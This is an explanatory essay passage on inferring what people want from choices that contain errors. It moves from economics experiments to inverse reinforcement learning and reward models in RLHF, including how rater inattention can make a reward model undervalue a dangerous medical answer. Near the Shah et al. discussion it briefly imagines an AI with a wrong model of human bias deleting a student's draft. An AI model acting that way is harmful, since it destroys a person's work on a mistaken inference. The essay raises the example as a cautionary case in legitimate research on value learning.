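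Knowing how someone's mind works can still help. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. These aims have exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same act.

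If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is low. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that this works only if we know what the symbols in the program stand for, and the symbols in a brain aren't labelled.

Scientists may be able to rule out one of the two explanations by testing whether a signal in Alice's brain changes with the cards or with Bob's manner. But even if the signal follows the cards and she calls when it is high, she may want to win, or she may want to lose and reliably do the opposite of what would help her lose. To exclude the second possibility, we have to assume that people's calculations generally serve their aims.

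### How much do we have to assume?

Observing behaviour can't supply this kind of premise, which is a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call it a normative assumption. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People constantly judge that others have made mistakes, and they often agree with each other about these judgements. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

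One reader of Armstrong's post thought that this made the theorem much less worrying, because very modest assumptions exclude the absurd cases. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational account implies that he wanted to stab himself, and he suggested that one such example is enough to reject it.

Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The observer has to keep adding information until only the right one remains, which amounts to writing it by hand. The reader answered that each example excludes a large group of harmful reward functions, not just one, so the proportion of harmful ones should fall quickly. Armstrong wanted to see the assumptions stated explicitly before he trusted them, and suspected they would look harder the more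 explicit they became.

Another reader proposed inferring what people want by assuming they are much better than random at getting it. But if human activity were making a terrible future more likely than random activity would, a machine using this rule might conclude that people want that future. The reader also noticed that the rule tends to pick out simple side effects of what people do, such as increasing disorder in the universe.

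The reader with the sandwich was right that the theorem alone is a weak argument against learning what people want, since it shows only that some assumption is necessary. Armstrong didn't want to abandon the attempt either. But the dessert example supports his view that excluding absurd cases is the easy part. If we assume that the woman wants something and is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, we can rule out the first three rows of the table, but not the last two, which are the ones her friends were arguing about.

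### What remains unclear about rational people

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually start by assuming a planner. In economics, dynamic discrete choice models describe people making a series of decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of the two are mathematically the same model. Both assume that people are more likely to choose actions with higher value, as in Boltzmann rationality, and that an action's value includes its later consequences.

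For the woman at the dessert trolley, this gives

ln(chance of eating ÷ chance of skipping) = long-run value of eating − long-run value of skipping.

If she eats dessert 73 per cent of the time, eating is worth 1 more to her than skipping. But the observer can't tell how much of that comes from the cake and how much from what happens afterwards. Give every state *s* any number Φ(*s*), and let β be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Then the reward function

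r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (average Φ of the next state)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. This change is called reward shaping. It deducts the discounted value of each state's bonus one step before she receives it, so every plan that starts from the same state gains the same amount in total. As Kang explains, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity left in the economists' model when the discount factor and the consequences of each action are known.

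Suppose β is 0.9, eating cake leads to a heavy morning and skipping it leads to a light one. Skipping and light mornings are worth 0. Giving heavy mornings a Φ of 10 turns the first column of this table into the second:

| | She likes cake | She likes heavy mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating cake | 1 | −8 |
| Reward for a heavy morning | 0 | 10 |
| Chance that she eats the cake | 73% | 73% |
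| Chance if a surcharge makes the cake worth 1 less | 50% | 50% |
| Chance if a pill prevents heavy mornings | 73% | 0.03% |

Both reward functions give the same prediction about the surcharge, because it subtracts the same known amount from each and they still differ only by shaping. Their predictions about the pill can differ, because the pill changes what eating leads to. Rawat and Rust (2026) make the same distinction in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. They report proofs that some important predictions about changed conditions hold for every reward function that fits the behaviour, but warn that others depend on which one the researcher picks. For instance, a self-driving car may perform well in the city where it learned its rewards and fail in the countryside.

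One reward function in this family gives each action the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. It fits her behaviour perfectly, but it predicts that she will act the same way whatever the consequences, even if the cake is poisoned.

Economists usually pick a reward function by fixing the reward of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because any anchor can fit how the woman behaves now, but if we fix the reward for getting up on a heavy morning at 0 and she in fact enjoys heavy mornings, we will be wrong about the pill.

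Watching her both with and without the pill is better, but it still doesn't show which part of her behaviour is error. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The proof relies on knowing her planner and knowing that it is the same in both environments, so it doesn't solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem. If she stops eating cake when she takes the pill, she may have been eating it because she liked heavy mornings, or the pill may have strengthened her will.

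Rawat and Rust say that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people with bounded rationality. Sometimes researchers can assume the rewards and infer the errors instead. Rust and three colleagues did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that servers want to win, inferred the servers' beliefs about where to aim from their choices, and attributed their poor decisions to distorted beliefs. It is much harder to be sure what someone wants when they are choosing a dessert.

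## What evidence can show that a choice was a mistake?

The woman who resolved to skip dessert and then ate cake had two friends who disagreed about whether the resolution or eating the cake was the mistake. Her behaviour alone can't settle their argument, so an experimenter has to add an assumption. The assumption helps only if it is easier to accept than the conclusion it supports.

Experimenters have mostly used two methods. One is to remove the thing a person supposedly cares about and see whether she behaves the same way. If she still pays into a common pot when nobody else can benefit, concern for others can't be the whole explanation. This method assumes that she noticed the change and that nothing else about the choice changed. The other method is to show her what she did and ask whether she stands by it, which assumes that her later judgement is better than her earlier one.

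### Cooperating with a computer

In a public goods game, like the one Fehr and Gächter used, players can put money into a common pot. Suppose there are four players, and every £1 in the pot pays 40p to each of them. A player who puts in £1 loses 60p, while the other three gain £1.20 between them. She may contribute out of generosity, or because she hasn't worked out that it loses her money.

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion as explanations for cooperation. In one version of the game, he paid players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, so one player could move up only if another moved down, and contributing could no longer make the whole group better off. He attributed the remaining contributions to confusion. He concluded that about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game came from people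 who understood that they would earn more by keeping their money but contributed out of kindness.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play a public-goods game with computers instead of other people. The players still divided into the types economists had found in games between humans. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when the rest of the group contributes more. They did this even though nobody else gained from their contributions. The conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free-riders to misunderstand the game, although all the players had answered control questions meant to ensure they understood it.

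Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied with two modified versions of this experiment in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They required players to pass a quiz about the incentives before starting. Players contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5 per cent of players in one study and 4 per cent in the other misunderstood the game. They suggested that people who contributed with computers were mainly following social norms.

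Using the same data, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of players in the second study who had passed the quiz still got the 2016 experiment's comprehension question wrong. The question asked whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because each £1 she contributes loses her 60p whatever they do. A quiz might ask a player to calculate what she would earn from a given set of contributions, and she can do that correctly without noticing that her best contribution is always the same.

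Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also argued that the evidence was insufficient. Wang and colleagues answered both letters. In their reply to Strømland and colleagues, they argued that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing new experiments, but it doesn't help us interpret the earlier ones, in which many players may have been confused.

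The way contributions fall as people play more rounds is also evidence for confusion. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games and found that the decline fits people who start out mistaken and learn from what they earn. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes an experiment that controlled what players could see. Contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others gave. More than half of the participants said they were trying to earn as much as possible for themselves. But telling players outright which contributions earn the most for them and for the group has not significantly changed how much they give, which is evidence against confusion.

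The dispute was still open in 2026, partly because the computer test can't distinguish confusion from habit. Someone who has learned to match what others do may go on matching when the others are machines, just as people may keep following a rule of punishing cheats when nobody is watching. If she contributes to a pot shared only with computers, she isn't thinking about anyone's welfare at that moment, but she may still understand the payoffs. The test does show that an observer can't treat every pound contributed as a measure of how much people care about each other.

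### Risky choices without the risk

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people value gambles. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the theory predicts that people will pay more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. Many economists treat these patterns as preferences about risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this interpretation by removing the risk.

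In one experiment, people valued lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and also "mirrors" of those lotteries, such as 10 per cent of $25 for certain. The lottery's value to someone may depend on her taste for risk. But the mirror is just $2.50, so anyone who wants money and pays $4 for it has made a mistake. This is an unusually good test because the observer can work out the right answer while knowing almost nothing about her preferences.

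People's valuations of the mirrors showed the same patterns as their valuations of the lotteries, often just as strongly. They behaved as if they were misjudging probabilities and fearing losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and they couldn't lose. People who showed a pattern more strongly in the mirrors also tended to show it in the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour comes from the difficulty of valuing something when its value has to be worked out from several parts.

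In a comment on Oprea's paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data and blamed a confusing design for the similarity in how participants valued lotteries and mirrors. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and this group produced most of the similarity. They were 5 to 10 times as likely as people in earlier studies to choose an option that was worse in every respect. In a revised version of the comment, the critics reported that participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors at what they were worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

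Careless answers can imitate prospect theory without anyone having unusual preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of people value every mirror correctly and 20 per cent name a random amount between nothing and $25, which averages $12.50:

| Mirror | True value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 per cent of $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

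On average, the group seems to overvalue small percentages and undervalue large ones, although no individual does so systematically. The median answer avoids this problem as long as most people answer correctly.

In his longer reply, Oprea argued that the critics' median results were fragile and that medians represented the overall tendencies poorly. Simonsohn (2025) defended the medians in a further post. Oprea also said that some of the criticisms addressed claims he hadn't made. He wrote in his *Reply to Data Colada* that he doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of what people do, but is asking what exactly it describes.

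This dispute also remained unsettled in 2026. The critics have shown that the mirrors don't prove what they seemed to, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery still thinks there is risk. But if complexity causes the patterns, the people who find the task hardest should show them most, and excluding everyone who failed the comprehension questions removes those people. The remaining quarter are good evidence that some people depart from expected value because of risk itself, but they can't show how much of everyone else's behaviour is preference.

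### Rules that people choose and then break

In 1954 Leonard Savage described changing his mind about a pair of gambles. His first answers had broken the independence condition, and when he noticed this he reversed one of them. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he accepted that in an important sense preferences can't be wrong.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, based an experiment on this idea. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw diagrams of six general rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they could have it applied to a choice or choose for themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of C if the experimenters picked that rule for payment. About 85 per cent of the time, participants preferred to have the rule applied.

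They then chose among lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. For example, a participant might face these options:

- **Black:** a 20 per cent chance of $10
- **Grey:** a 40 per cent chance of $6
- **White:** a 20 per cent chance of $7

White is plainly worse than black, yet some people chose black when white, grey and black were all available, and grey when white was missing. These choices break the same condition as those of Sen's polite dinner guest. The guest had a reason to care how many apples were in the basket, but it is hard to see why white should matter. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

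Finally, participants saw each broken rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. The screen didn't recommend any of these. The results for some of the rules were as follows, leaving out a few people who made other changes:

| Rule | Changed their choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left both alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option shouldn't change the choice among the rest | 78% | 2% | 19% |
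| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take the lottery with better chances throughout) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposites of all six rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The last row is there because people may change their choices just to look consistent or to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Participants accepted these only about 10 per cent of the time. When they broke an opposite rule they had accepted, they gave up the rule more often than they changed their choices. Among those who resolved the conflict, 36 per cent changed their choices, compared with 79 per cent for the sensible rules.

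People who accept a silly rule may be unusual in other ways, so it helps to look only at those who accepted both a sensible rule and its silly opposite. They changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40 per cent of cases and the silly one in 19 per cent. Pressure to seem consistent may therefore explain a good part of the revisions, but not all of them.

It may explain everything in the case of independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit independence 31 per cent of the time and to fit its opposite equally often. People who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to bring their choices into line with independence than to abandon it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. This is some evidence against the view that careful reflection leads people to expected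 utility theory.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated each decision as independent evidence, although many came from the same person, and had given more weight to rules with more questions. After correcting for these problems as far as they could, Bayle and colleagues found that people revised more for the sensible rules overall, but only transitivity and the rule about removing options showed a significant difference individually. For some of the other rules, very few people had accepted the opposite rule, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

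They also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the rule about removing options. On average, participants who broke the rule changed their choices to fit it in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. This confirms that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Even for this rule, though, participants did not correct most violations in this way.

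People who leave a violation alone may not have meant it. Bayle and colleagues lean towards thinking that people do mean their violations of independence, since other researchers have found that people go on breaking it after hearing the arguments in its favour. But participants left almost half of their violations of dominance alone, even though nine in ten had accepted it and it is hard to see why anyone would want worse chances throughout. Many of them probably didn't see the problem, or were tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31 per cent of violations alone at their first opportunity to revise a given rule and 40 per cent at their last, although the difference could be chance. In a version where it cost $1 to refuse a rule, and people had more revisions to consider, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

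*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that if people intentionally keep violating the axioms of expected utility theory, the theory may be the wrong standard for judging them. If a person revises her choice, that is decent evidence that she now sees it as a mistake, but if she leaves it unchanged, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't one.

### Knowing the answer and still getting it wrong

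Some failures persist even after people are told what to do. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) gave people a computerised "money machine" with two buttons. Each press paid one cent after a delay. One button was always two seconds faster than the other, but using it slowed both buttons for the next ten presses.

Suppose the slow button takes 4 seconds and the fast one 2, but both take 0.4 seconds longer for each time the fast button was used in the last ten presses. Pressing the fast button saves 2 seconds now but adds 10 × 0.4 = 4 seconds over the next ten presses. Someone who always uses the slow button earns a cent every 4 seconds, or 225 cents in a 15-minute session, while someone who always uses the fast one earns a cent every 2 + 4 = 6 seconds, or 150 cents. Herrnstein and colleagues call the habit of choosing whatever is better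 at the moment melioration. They compare it to working late so often that life at home gets worse, which makes the office even more attractive.

Thirty-six people took part in an experiment, in three groups of 12. The first group got no hint. The second was told that using a button repeatedly might affect the speed of both buttons. The third was told exactly which button sped both up and which slowed both down.

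| Hint | Use of the fast button near the end | People close to the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| Vague | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Explicit | 40% | 3 of 12 |

Even with the explicit hint, most people lost money. When the researchers asked those who had ignored the hint why, some had no clear answer. Others said they hadn't believed it, or that their experience with the machine had led them to doubt it. Several people in the groups with hints could state a sensible strategy afterwards, although they had pressed the wrong button more than a quarter of the time.

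Participants may have just liked getting coins quickly. The researchers tested this in another experiment, with 64 people, by making each coin a loss in one of two sessions. Impatience for the next coin would then lead people to the better button, because using the fast button slowed the losses overall. People did slightly better when losing coins than when earning them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience may therefore explain a little of the behaviour. The four authors disagreed about whether the results with hints supported an explanation based on motives or on understanding.

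These results weaken one argument from the public goods games. Players who don't change what they do after being told the best strategy may be cooperating on purpose, or they may not have believed or absorbed what they heard. A wrong press on the money machine is easier to interpret because no other player gains from it, so kindness can't be the reason.

### Which choices should count?

Governments face the same problem when they design pensions or tax cigarettes, because they need to know what people want as well as what people do. Economists in the field of behavioural welfare economics disagree about how to find out.

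Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed to rely on choices as far as possible. In their approach,

x is better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is also available.

If a person chooses x in some circumstances and y in others, the rule doesn't rank the two options. To rank more options, the economist can discard choices that people made under suspect conditions. One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Her choice doesn't show that she wanted to be run over, because she plainly misunderstood her situation. The shopper's choice of the £30 kettle is similar if he didn't know about the shop round the corner.

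This works well when the observer can check what the person believed against the facts, but it is much less helpful with the dessert trolley. The woman chooses at noon to skip dessert and chooses in the evening to eat it, so the rule doesn't rank the two. If we discard the evening choice because the sight of cake clouded her judgement, we conclude that she wants to skip dessert. If we discard the noon choice because a magazine had made her anxious about her weight, we conclude that she wants the cake. With Bernheim and Rangel's method we can say clearly what her friends disagree about, but one of them still has to show that a choice is suspect.

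Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that economists can learn about mistakes from choices if they add assumptions about what people want. For example, after a fair coin lands heads three times, a man might choose a bet that pays £9 if the next toss is tails over one that pays £10 if it is heads. If he prefers more money to less and cares how the coin lands only because of the money, he must think tails is more likely, since otherwise he would have chosen the larger prize. The coin is fair, so he is wrong, and we know this without measuring his attitude to risk.

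The inference fails if he likes betting on tails for its own sake, but few people do, and the experimenter can check by offering him the same bet before any tosses. The inferences from Oprea's mirrors and Herrnstein's money machine depend on equally mild assumptions about money. For the cake, we would have to assume either that she wants to eat it or that she doesn't, which is what we are trying to discover.

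### Is there a rational agent inside?

All of these methods assume that removing a person's errors would reveal what she really wants. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) attacked this idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argued that behavioural welfare economists imagine a perfectly rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's actions. These economists then try to work out what the inner agent would have chosen.

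Their objection is easiest to see in a cafeteria, where a customer takes whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front of the counter. An economist may say that she has a true preference between the two, and that the layout interferes with it. Suppose she has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. She knows that the layout affects her, and she still wants whichever she sees first. It isn't clear what mistake she is making. Good reasoning can help her work out which option has more sugar, but it can't give her a preference that she doesn't have.

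The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that economists needn't believe in an inner agent to correct for errors. They can treat corrected preferences as evidence of what would be good for someone. This is reasonable for the American in London, since we can work out what she would do if her belief about the traffic were corrected. But Infante and his colleagues asked whether removing errors always leaves a single answer, and Hausman's reply doesn't show that it does.

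Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a revised choice reveals a preference the person already had. Someone who chose black from a set of three lotteries and grey from a set of two can become consistent by choosing black both times or grey both times. The rule she accepted requires only that the two choices match. She may agree that she made a mistake but have no settled preference between black and grey until she revises. One participant said that the lotteries where they had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had ended up changing all of those choices to follow the rule.

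If Infante and his colleagues are right about such cases, the difficulty goes beyond the proof that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which leaves open that one of them is the person's own. The woman at the counter may have no hidden function to recover, because her preference depends on the layout or on which choice she revises first. This is probably not true of everything she does. Some preferences seem more stable, since the shopper would take the £22 kettle however anyone told him about it, and nobody at the money machine seems to have wanted fewer coins.

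## How well can an AI learn values by modelling human error?

The shopper's preference for the cheaper kettle seems stable enough for a machine to learn. For the machine to learn it from his behaviour, its designer has to assume a planner and then infer the reward function. The assumed planner will always be somewhat wrong, because nobody has a complete theory of human error. The method is therefore useful only if a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function, which is Hadamard's stability condition.

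### The usual planner

Most methods for learning rewards assume Boltzmann rationality, which also follows from rational inattention when all the options look alike beforehand. The chance that someone chooses option *i* is

P(i) = e^(k × vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(k × vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the option's value to them and *k* measures how reliably they choose well. If *k* is 0 they choose at random, and as *k* grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

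With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = reward of A − reward of B.

The *k* has disappeared because it only sets the unit of reward. Developers of language models use this model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second program, the reward model, to score answers so that differences in score predict people's choices. If 73 per cent of people prefer one answer, its score should be 1 higher than the other's, and if 88 per cent do, it should be 2 higher. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

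The formula allows only for random mistakes, and it assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. If someone makes the same mistake most of the time, the formula treats it as a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. Suppose instead that he smokes on nine days out of ten. With a *k* of 1, the formula implies that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than not smoking. Watching him for another year would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. The estimate is good enough for predicting how often he will smoke, but not for helping him.

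### Putting biases into the planner

Evans and colleagues added temptation to the planner. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, we divide the reward by one plus the number of days of delay. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to him now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so he plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes his mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

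In one example, a woman walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This is a poor plan whatever she wanted. If she wanted doughnuts, another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. If the model of her planning includes temptation, the walk makes sense. She preferred the café when she set out, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts once she was near them.

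Evans and colleagues also considered someone who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. If the planner leaves out temptation, the best guess is that she prefers doughnuts. When their program allowed for temptation, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, which isn't much better than chance. That probability rises if the researchers assume in advance that people seldom act at random. They also asked 120 people to explain walks like these, and temptation was the most popular explanation. But the participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and onlookers can agree with the program and still be wrong.

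Choosing the wrong bias can do more harm than leaving biases out. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. If an AI's model of human planning included hyperbolic discounting as its only bias, the AI might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

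Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by learning the planner from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave like them. Behaviour alone can't show which parts come from the planner and which from the reward, so they had to assume that people plan the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that people are close to optimal or that the observer already knows what people want in some tasks. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so inexactly that its errors outweighed the gain. A better network could plan more exactly, but the designer would still have to make both assumptions.

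### What mistakes can reveal

Mistakes can also be useful to an observer. A perfect chooser takes the better kettle every time, whether it is better by £1 or by £100. Someone who makes more mistakes when less is at stake reveals both which kettle is better and by how much. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some cases behaviour reveals everything about a Boltzmann-rational person's rewards but nothing about a perfectly rational person's.

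The researchers also simulated eight kinds of bias in small artificial environments. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias let an observer who knew about it learn more about the reward function than from perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, each driver had one of four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever function they had. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step planners provided about as much information as narrowing the four possible reward functions to two, while watching the seven-step planners provided almost none.

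The observer gains this information only if he assumes the right planner. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping their initial beliefs. In many cases, though, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging evidence that the method can tolerate some error about the bias, but all the people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that testing the method on real people would require knowing their true rewards, which experimenters could only find out by making assumptions about those people's errors.

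### A small error in the planner

A mistake about *k* does no harm. If an observer thinks *k* is 2 when it is 1, all his estimated rewards are half the size they should be, but they rank every plan correctly. Other mistakes are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the reward function. Skalse and Abate count two reward functions as close if they rank plans similarly, so that a machine could safely act on one in place of the other.

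The woman at the dessert trolley shows how this can happen. As before, she eats the cake 73 per cent of the time, so eating is worth 1 more to her than skipping, and a heavy morning follows. Here are two reward functions she might have, with skipping dessert and light mornings worth 0:

| | Cake | Heavy morning | Value of eating if the discount factor is 0.90 | Value of eating if it is 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
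| She likes cake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She adores cake and dreads heavy mornings | 181 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose her discount factor is 0.91 and she simply likes cake. An observer who knows this discount factor can reject the second row, because it predicts that she would usually skip dessert. If he assumes 0.90 instead, both rows fit perfectly. If he then picks the second row, a machine that acts on it and discounts as she does will keep the cake away from her. With rewards of 1,801 and −2,000, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would be enough to allow this mistake.

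Skalse and Abate proved similar results for small errors about what actions lead to and for small errors in the observed behaviour. For example, a woman who eats cake 50.1 per cent of the time and one who eats it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Assuming that people are perfectly rational is worse still. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this assumption tolerates no misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

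All these results are about the worst case. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also finds that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors if they are chosen for that purpose. But under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward function fits best, rarely holds in practice, and that another, a technical condition, may not usually hold.

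A designer could exclude the second row of the table by ruling out such large rewards. Skalse and Abate think restrictions of this kind may help, but the designer has to be sure that the person's true reward function is still allowed. It could include rewards that large, since some people do love cake and dread the morning after.

### Close or hidden

If the woman eats cake half the time because she hardly cares either way, getting her preference backwards costs her little. But a nearly even split can have other causes. Xing models people who compare AI answers with limited attention, starting from the idea of rational inattention. In this model,

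ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = default + k × (reward of A − reward of B).

The rewards are those a person would assign after careful thought. *k* measures how much attention the person pays to the difference that matters, and it can vary between comparisons. The default is a tendency to favour one answer for reasons other than its reward, such as its position on the screen or its familiar format.

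Suppose raters compare two pairs of medical answers, with no default:

| Pair of answers | Real difference in reward | Attention (k) | Raters who pick the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are correct, but one is slightly clearer | 0.2 | 1 | 55% |
| Both are fluent, but one gives a dangerous dose | 4 | 0.05 | 55% |

Xing says the first comparison is hard because the two options are close, and the second is hard because the difference between them is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a score difference of 0.2, so a language model trained on these scores would learn that the dangerous dose hardly matters.

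More raters wouldn't help to tell the pairs apart, because their votes depend only on *k* multiplied by the difference, which is 0.2 for both pairs. Even identifying the better answer in either pair with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes more than 80 votes. Halving the attention would roughly quadruple that number.

Even splits can also come from people who can't compare the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that raters usually have to pick one answer. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick differently each time, and a machine built on the assumption that she can always compare them will wrongly treat her changing choices as error.

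### Every majority right and the ranking wrong

Since a mistake about *k* is harmless when *k* is the same for every choice, we might expect limited attention to distort only the sizes of the rewards. Xing shows that it can also reverse their order. In his example, three answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters see each pair equally often and have no defaults, but they notice some differences much more easily than others. With one choice of numbers, the results are:

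| Pair | Real difference | Attention (k) | Raters who pick the better answer | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

In each pair, most raters choose the better answer, but the fitted scores put B above A. When all pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores rank answers by their total number of wins. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B scores higher because its advantage over C is easy to see.

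No set of scores could fit the raters' votes exactly. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so scores that fit both would give 2.4 for A over C, but the votes give only 0.4. A developer can test for such inconsistency by checking whether the log odds around each loop of comparisons add up to zero.

Scores can pass this check and still be wrong. If raters like a confident tone, and each answer gets a fixed bonus for it, the scores can fit every vote perfectly while partly measuring tone. Xing also proves that votes alone can never separate reward, attention and defaults. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose A over B. A may be better, or B may be far better but nobody notices why, and a default of 0.4 towards A explains the votes. Any set of rewards can fit the votes in this way. If we rule out defaults, the rewards must agree with the majority in each pair, but the votes still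 don't determine the sizes of the differences.

### Votes on chatbots

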